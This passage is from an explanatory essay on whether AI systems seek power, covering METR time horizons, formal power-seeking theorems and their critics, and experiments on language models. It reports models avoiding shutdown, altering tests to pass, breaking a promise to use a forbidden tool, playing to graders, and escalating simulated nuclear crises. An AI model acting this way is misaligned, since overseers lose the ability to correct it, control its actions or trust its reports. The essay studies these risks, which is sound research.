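| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
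| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They add that companies could hire cleverer chief executives for what they already pay.

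The table also contains evidence for the other side, because chief executives' scores rise steadily with company size. This suggests that intelligence makes some difference at the top, though it doesn't prove that cleverer people run companies better, since boards may simply prefer them.

Selection on other traits could explain the modest averages, as one commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay points out. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten independent traits, such as intelligence, energy, charm and luck. Someone whose combined total is three standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be 3 ÷ √10 = 0.95 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is close to the 0.85 in the table. Low averages are therefore compatible with each extra bit of intelligence helping as much as an equal gain in any other trait.

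Under the same made-up formula, someone ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in the other nine traits would have a total 10 ÷ √10 = 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, enough for the top 0.1%. No human is that far above the mean in intelligence, so we can't tell from data on Swedish men whether the formula would still hold or whether the benefits would run out long before that point. Edelman later agreed with a critic that the argument about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

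Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about persuasion, and remark that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog knows the limits of superior intelligence. A commenter replies that a person is clearly better at this than another dog would be, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. This suggests that a large gap in intelligence makes new methods available, which we would not see by comparing dogs with each other.

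### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

Barak and Edelman wrote when language models could do little without supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has since measured the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

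METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. METR then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

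The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was now doubling every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor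 of 2.3. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

These results count against any reading of claim 4 that says models will remain unable to carry out long chains of actions. A day-long software task involves many steps, and models now often find and fix their own mistakes along the way. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or autumn 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2030.

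A horizon of 2,000 hours would still not mean that a model could carry out a good one-year plan. METR measures how much human work a task requires, not how long a model can run by itself or how long the results take to appear. A programmer on a year-long project can test the code every few minutes, whereas a board that decides in an afternoon to build a factory may wait eight years to learn whether it was a good idea. Even the year-long software project has a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, because someone can judge the finished program.

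METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs: they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need little knowledge of a particular workplace. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that the November update included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

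The gap also appears inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference may come from the projections rather than METR's measurements, as others made the projections from benchmark scores.

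Time horizons therefore show fast progress at the kind of work Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well, but they leave claim 1 largely untested. A direct test would compare companies run by AI, by people with AI advisers, and by people alone, over enough years for their strategies to succeed or fail. Claude began running its small shop at Anthropic in 2025, so even that business won't have a five-year record before 2030.

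## The power-seeking theorem: do most goals favour keeping options open?

A system that could plan years ahead would still need a reason to seek power. Bostrom argued informally that almost any final goal would give it one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of that argument: in many environments, most goals make it best to keep options open, which usually includes staying switched on. The critics discussed below accept the proof but dispute what it implies about AI systems that people train.

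### How the theorem measures power

The theorem is about Markov decision processes (MDPs), which describe choices using states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. In Pac-Man, a state is one arrangement of the maze, the ghosts and the player, and an action is a move in some direction. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent gets whenever it is in that state. Turner and colleagues assume that the number of states is finite and that the agent always knows which one it is in.

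A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, because a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ^t of its value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total, and V\*(s) stands for that total when the agent starts in state s. The power of a state is then:

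POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Each part of the formula has a purpose:

- V\*(s) measures how well an agent could achieve one particular goal from state s if it made no mistakes.
- E takes the average over many reward functions, so that power doesn't depend on any single goal.
- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does next.
- The weights on future rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ ÷ (1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) ÷ γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Otherwise power would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

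Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets only that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states at the next step picks the better one, which gives 2/3 on average. With k such states, power is k ÷ (k + 1). Under these assumptions, extra options soon add little, and going from nine to ten raises power by less than 0.01.

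### What "most goals" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues needed a way to count them. They take a reward function and list every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, and they call this list the function's orbit. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 on three states, for example, have six arrangements. An action is better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

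"Most" can therefore mean as little as half. The count also gives every arrangement the same weight, though developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### The two main results

Both results compare two sets of options based on whether one contains a copy of the other. Set X contains a copy of set Y if swapping the names of some states turns every option in Y into an option in X.

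One result holds for any discount rate. It concerns two actions, a and b, that lead to separate parts of the environment. Let F(a) be the set of possible futures after a, where a future records how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. If F(a) contains a copy of F(b), then for every γ:

P(a is optimal) ≥most P(b is optimal)

Most reward functions favour the action that leaves more options open. Under similar conditions, that action also tends to lead to more power as the formula defines it.

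The proof swaps the rewards of matching states. If a reward function makes b strictly better, the swap makes a strictly better, because the rewards that could be reached through b can now be reached through a. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour a as favour b.

The other result covers agents that don't discount (γ = 1), and it applies to many more environments. Such an agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the outcomes it settles into count, such as staying in one state forever or going round a loop. Let D and D′ be two sets of these lasting outcomes. If D contains a copy of D′, and the agent's other worthwhile outcomes use none of the same states, then:

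P(an outcome in D is optimal) ≥most P(an outcome in D′ is optimal)

An orbit is the set of goals you get by shuffling one goal's rewards among the states in every possible way. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. If the agent could settle in at least two other states, no orbit has a majority of goals that favour shutdown, and some have a majority that favour avoiding it.

### One shutdown state against three others

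Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can either shut down or go on to one of three other end states. The four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible orders, so shutting down is best in a quarter of cases. The fraction is the same if the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, because each state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

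Each of the other three end states is also best only a quarter of the time. Shutdown differs from them at the first step, where shutting down rules out three end states and staying on rules out only one.

An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a position with three possible lasting outcomes and another leads to a position with only two of those three. The position with three has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal only a third of the time, when the extra outcome is the best, because the other route reaches the other two more directly.

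The result also depends on whether goals reward actions or the situations that follow. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every first move except going down is fatal. If goals reward the first move itself, most favour a fatal move, because four of the five moves are fatal. If goals reward later situations, most favour going down, because a living player can reach far more situations. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect self-preservation from an agent that cares only about which actions it takes.

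### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that designers could reverse the 3-to-1 count in favour of avoiding shutdown. They would replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the three other end states remain. If all twelve rewards come from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve.

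Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that defenders who make it give up the style of argument behind the theorem. If the number of harmless states doesn't matter, it also doesn't matter much that shutdown is only one state.

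Tarsney gives an argument for survival that doesn't depend on counting states. He compares the lotteries each option makes available, where a lottery is a set of final outcomes with their probabilities. An agent that stays on can do nothing, which Tarsney supposes would lead to the same lottery as shutting down, or it can do other things, so staying on offers every lottery that shutdown offers and more. He proves that an agent with a random goal, which always picks the option with the highest expected value by that goal, is more likely than not to choose the option with the larger set of lotteries. Adding states to Dreamland doesn't weaken this argument, because an agent inside Dreamland can't do what it could have done outside.

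Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. An agent that refuses to shut down and then sits idle still uses electricity, and its owners now know that it disobeyed them. If it wants to save energy or be obedient, it can achieve something by shutting down that it can't achieve by staying on.

### From useful to pursued

Even if power would help with most goals, agents might not pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims:

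1. Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Most people who do pursue money don't want to rule the world.

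Catastrophic goal pursuit requires an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that wants something else so much that it would accept human disempowerment to get it. A slightly misaligned agent, such as one that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, would hardly be dangerous. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were superintelligent and its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. But Turner had already answered this kind of argument in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), pointing out that a system can know what people want without being motivated to do it.

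Thorstad presents Dreamland as a problem of threat durability, because a threat that designers can easily remove is not durable. He has two further objections to the theorem.

He calls one of them premise shifting. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires agents that want enough power to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues try to fill this gap by conjecturing that agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that power in their sense is just a better position from which to pursue one's goals, which might be to save the whales. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with. Tarsney adds that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If friends ordering pizza will all go along with any suggestion,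 each of them has complete power over the order.

The best reply is that resisting shutdown creates a conflict even if the agent's goal is mild. People who want to switch it off become an obstacle, so it has a reason to weaken them. How far it would go depends on what other ways it has to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent that could protect itself with a hidden copy would have less need to control anyone.

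The other objection, which Thorstad calls motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on the values it has and isn't influenced by possible rearrangements of them. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but training may be very unlikely to produce those rearrangements.

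This is his most serious objection because it applies no matter how designers arrange the environment. To answer it, defenders of the theorem need evidence about which goals training produces.

### Imperfect agents and trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli showed that similar results hold for agents that aren't optimal. The results depend on whether the agent's decision-making procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be a reward function or just a number. If every setting that leads to set A has n distinct rearrangements that lead to set B, then in every orbit (a setting and all its rearrangements), at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

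In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, for instance, the player can die to a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. If these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, dying to the ghost has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and eating a fruit does in the other four. Even a procedure that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random favours fruit by 2 to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always picks the ghost, because that procedure is not retargetable.

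Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable learning methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early method for learning to play Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items could not make it go elsewhere. A method that explores well could find a sword in another room and go there whenever swords were worth more than keys. If this is right, ability and motive are not fully separate, because a system has to be able to reach powerful positions before a change of goal can direct it to them.

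In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. Their example is the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so an agent's learned goal could have been either to get the coin or to reach the end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ran to the end instead of getting the coin.

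An agent's behaviour in training gives no evidence about the rewards of states it never visited, so swapping those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose the agent faces a new choice between shutting down, which gives a reward once, and going to another state that it can keep revisiting. Let V be the number of visits it could make there, with later visits discounted, and suppose V is greater than 1. If shutdown is best, its reward must be higher than the other state's. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the higher one repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.

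With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n goals that don't. So at least n ÷ (n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 75% for three states and 90% for nine.

The result is stronger for agents with long horizons. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and then stay there, V = γ^(k−1) ÷ (1 − γ). V is greater than 1 only for states one step away when γ = 0.5, but for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9.

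Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions openly, and the most doubtful is that training picks at random from the goals that fit. Their own CoinRun example casts doubt on this, because the agent kept to a simple habit that had worked in training instead of acting as if the rewards of unfamiliar states had been shuffled. Such a habit can be dangerous, but predicting it requires knowledge of how training works, which counting goals doesn't provide.

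Turner later became more doubtful about applying the theorems. In his 2022 thesis, he predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and he thought there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. He now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. Reward in training adjusts a network, but the network need not adopt reward as its goal, just as a child praised for tidying may come to value tidiness, praise or neither. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that the field of alignment is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas" and criticises prominent arguments based on counting possible AI systems. He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to agents that plan with goals of their own.

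The table sets out what the three theorems prove.

| Theorem | Kind of agent | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Optimal for its reward function | No orbit has a majority for shutdown | Finite, fully visible environment; no discounting; at least one other state to settle in |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any retargetable procedure | The larger set of outcomes wins by at least n to 1 | n distinct rearrangements redirect the agent |
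| Krakovna and Kramar | Trained, with a learned goal | At least n ÷ (n + 1) of the goals that fit training avoid shutdown | A random choice among those goals; a patient agent; a new situation cut off from all training states |

None of the theorems shows whether training gives a system a goal in this sense, how likely each goal is, or how much harm the system would accept in pursuing its goal.

### What random desires favour

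Gallow starts from different assumptions and finds much weaker tendencies. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. No possible world is more likely than another to suit her, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the rest.

If Sia chooses once between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, so it is rarely very high or very low. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This square root is 1 for a guaranteed result, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely worlds. An act with a wider spread is more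 often the best or the worst option. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

This tendency to leave less to chance has no clear connection with power. If Sia is new and disruptive, her survival may leave more to chance than her destruction would. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. He does find a bias towards keeping her present desires, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

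The third bias Gallow describes, towards acts that allow more choices later, is the closest to the theorem. If three of Sia's four possible plans begin with staying on, her favourite plan probably begins that way too. But plans with more choices are also harder to predict, so they may leave more to chance. Gallow says he has "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

The weakest part of his model is the assumption that Sia's liking for one world is unrelated to her liking for any other. An agent that wants paperclips will like all worlds with many paperclips, and steel and money would help it reach most of them. Resources are more useful to an agent whose desires have patterns like this than they are to Sia. Patterns can also make an agent safer, because an agent that dislikes harming people will dislike every plan that involves it. These patterns come from training,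 so we again need evidence about training to predict what an agent will do.

### Why options can't always be ranked by power

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that agents add up rewards over time. His agents can have any goal about final outcomes, as long as they prefer some outcomes to others. If one position lets an agent do more than another towards any such goal, practically every agent will prefer it. Money might come close to giving that kind of advantage, if it raised the chance of success at almost anything.

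Real choices are usually less clear. A politician who joins a coalition, for example, gains a ministry but loses the freedom to criticise the government. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. The table gives the expected value of each option for two agents.

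| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the single bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the single good outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices, so we would need to know something about an agent's goals to predict what it will do.

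The difficulty largely disappears for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want it, and so would almost any other agent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may be little help in predicting what agents do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power and seeking more power is risky.

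### How limits on means weaken the motive

Limits on what an agent can achieve also reduce its reason to try to take control. Suppose an agent values complete control at 1, a failed takeover at 0 and its present position at S. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than S. A fairly content agent, with S = 0.9, needs a chance above 90%, while a discontented agent, with S = 0.1, needs only a chance above 10%.

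If a shortage of chips and robots cut the chance of success from 95% to 30%, the contented agent would no longer have a reason to try, but the discontented one still would. To deter the discontented agent, people would have to reduce the chance below 10% or improve its present position. The same limits would do less to discourage an agent from seeking small gains, such as an extra copy of itself or a little more computing time, because it would lose less by failing.

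If the agent expects chips and robots to become plentiful, it may do best to wait. It would then have a strong reason to avoid being switched off or retrained in the meantime.

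## Tests of language models: do they seek power when it would help?

We can't learn from the power-seeking theorems which goals training produces, so we need experiments on trained models. The most convincing result would be a model that gained control nobody had asked for, even though this hurt its performance on its assigned task. Few experiments come close to this, because a prompt that makes power useful usually also gives the model the goal that power would serve, as the instruction to maximise a bank balance did in the simulated shop.

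### InstrumentalEval

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human preferences. The two might behave differently because reinforcement learning on results favours any method that works, whereas people who rate answers will probably mark down one that suggests breaking into a server. But models trained in these two ways often differ in size, age and developer too, so a gap between them wouldn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

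The benchmark has 76 scenarios in six categories, including hacking, self-replication, deception and avoiding monitoring. Each scenario describes a situation and sets a task, and the model writes one answer. A follow-up study, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026), used GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 labelled answers "convergence" if they proposed or endorsed a strategy such as gaining extra access or hiding from monitors. The other labels were for refusals on safety grounds, ordinary answers and gibberish, which Hoscilowicz left out of the percentages.

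Hoscilowicz ended every scenario with one of two short sets of instructions. Under one, the model had to put finishing the task first and protect its ability to act, for instance by keeping control of the resources it needed. Under the other, it had to be transparent, obey human overrides, and avoid deception, replication and similar behaviour. The table gives the share of answers labelled as convergence for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 or 30 billion parameters.

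| Model | Told to protect its ability to act | Told to accept oversight | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

Used this way, the benchmark mostly measures how well a model follows instructions. One ending tells the model to do much of what the judge counts, and the other explicitly forbids it. The base models, which follow instructions less reliably, changed least. The study gives no rates for the scenarios without either ending, so we can infer little from it about what the models would do without those instructions. The answers are also only text, and a model that writes about copying itself might not do it if it had the tools.

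Hoscilowicz concludes instead that more capable models need not be harder to steer. The larger Instruct and Thinking models did have lower rates than the smaller ones when told to accept oversight. But the percentages imply only about 71 scored answers per model, so the two Instruct models differ by a single answer. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The large differences do show that steering works in both directions, so anyone who downloads such a model can get it to protect its own position by telling it to.

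### Nuclear crises with models in charge

A crisis simulation is a more demanding test because the model must deal with the consequences of its decisions on later turns. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

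On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. The models received descriptions of the options, without numbers showing how extreme each one was. Occasionally the simulator replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose choice it had replaced.

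| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, because both of its all-out wars were accidents. Still, the actions it had chosen were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so by the fourth turn of one game.

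No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting lines, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The structure of the game may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner, which gave players trying to win little reason to concede.

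A more general objection is that a model told to play a leader shows us the role, not its own aims. Histories and thrillers about the Cold War contain many ruthless leaders, and a model could imitate one without wanting power over anything. GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation. In games without a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to every rival. With a deadline it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against the other models. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only cause.)

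The role doesn't fully explain how the models behaved. Models in similar roles behaved differently, and Claude repeatedly threatened strategic strikes without launching an all-out one. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models handled a simulated crisis between the United States and China much more aggressively than national security experts did. If people in the same role show more restraint, some of the aggression must come from the models.

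The simulations are weak evidence that models seek power for purposes of their own. But whether the aims are the model's own hardly matters to a defence ministry that uses a model as an adviser, because the ministry will also give it a role and a goal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A different problem arises when models recognise that they are being tested. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether models follow the grader, the automatic process that scores their work, when users want something else. When a prompt described such a conflict, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its choice looked like loyalty to users, although its reason was to satisfy the grader.

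The researchers therefore used training to change what models believed, and kept the conflict out of the prompt. For example, the question might be which kind of quotation marks a model uses in its code, a choice that doesn't affect how the code runs.

1. The researchers describe two fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
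2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They describe what the authority wants but never how AI systems respond, so the model under test has no behaviour to copy.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks. If each copy uses the marks that its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is siding with the grader.

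The method includes a second authority because, in early experiments with only one, a model that learned what that authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too, so nobody could tell whom it was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues checked the improved method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. The method usually identified the right one, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

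They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Using a single run avoids comparing unrelated models. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, leadership or a made-up EU law. Choices among those three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

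Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference in points |
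|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

For the coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)) for a rate r, because a rate close to 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

The late version broke the promise at nearly the same rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed it. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise in 91% of attempts, even though, according to the same documents, leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this second result would probably conclude that the model was honest.

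A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report. Training that rewarded cheating also made models more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by altering the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

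Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, with reward-seeking. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves exactly as the developer wanted.

The o3 results come from one run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the method may not work on other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and say that a null result on a new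 model would be hard to interpret. Turner's point that a network need not adopt reward as its goal still stands, but the o3 run is evidence that training can push a model toward doing so.

### Why seeking reward is not yet seeking power

A model that uses single quotation marks to satisfy a grader gains nothing it could use for another purpose. The o3 version that broke its promise used a forbidden tool, but only to finish one coding task. Neither result shows a model gathering resources, gaining influence or keeping its options open.

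Whether a model has reason to seek power depends largely on how far ahead its goal extends. If the goal is only to score well on the present task, money or computing power that the model could use next month is worthless. If the goal is to score well for years, staying in use would help, and so might taking control of whatever produces the scores. Højmark and colleagues mention this possibility as an extreme case. They also cite research in which unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown.

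Some reward-seekers might already be seeking power. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking terminal if the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake, and instrumental if it wants the approval to protect some other aim. For example, a model might score well so that its developers don't retrain it, or so that they give it more responsibility later. The researchers' method can't separate the two kinds, because both follow the grader as long as the grader has power over them. The difference would show once the grader lost that power, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to please it. By that time, the developers might have given the model a lot of freedom because of its scores.

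Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal what it is seeking either. The two o3 versions the researchers studied most closely wrote about graders in 30–32% of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### How varied training could produce general motives

Training might favour an interest in graders over ordinary skill at each task because every training environment has a reward, so a habit of thinking about reward could help in all of them. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A later paper, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more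 common during reinforcement learning.

A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Let N be the total number of practice attempts, n the number in one environment, and c the fraction of the benefit that carries over from practice elsewhere. The effective practice that a strategy gets for that environment is:

n + c × (N − n)

With 10,000 attempts in a single environment, a trick that works only there and a habit that works everywhere can each get up to 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. If the developer spreads those attempts over 100 environments, the trick gets only 100, while a general habit with c = 0.2 gets 100 + 0.2 × 9,900 = 2,080, about 20 times as much. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to exams. A student with one evening to revise for ten of them will do better to practise general exam technique than to memorise one textbook.

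*Physics of RL* analyzes a fuller toy model, which divides attempts into those where the model being trained reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Reasoning about reward becomes more common if it already earns higher scores, or if the model improves at it fast enough to overtake the alternative. Transfer between environments strengthens both effects. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, but in the toy model it can do so even from a very rare start if the environments are varied enough.

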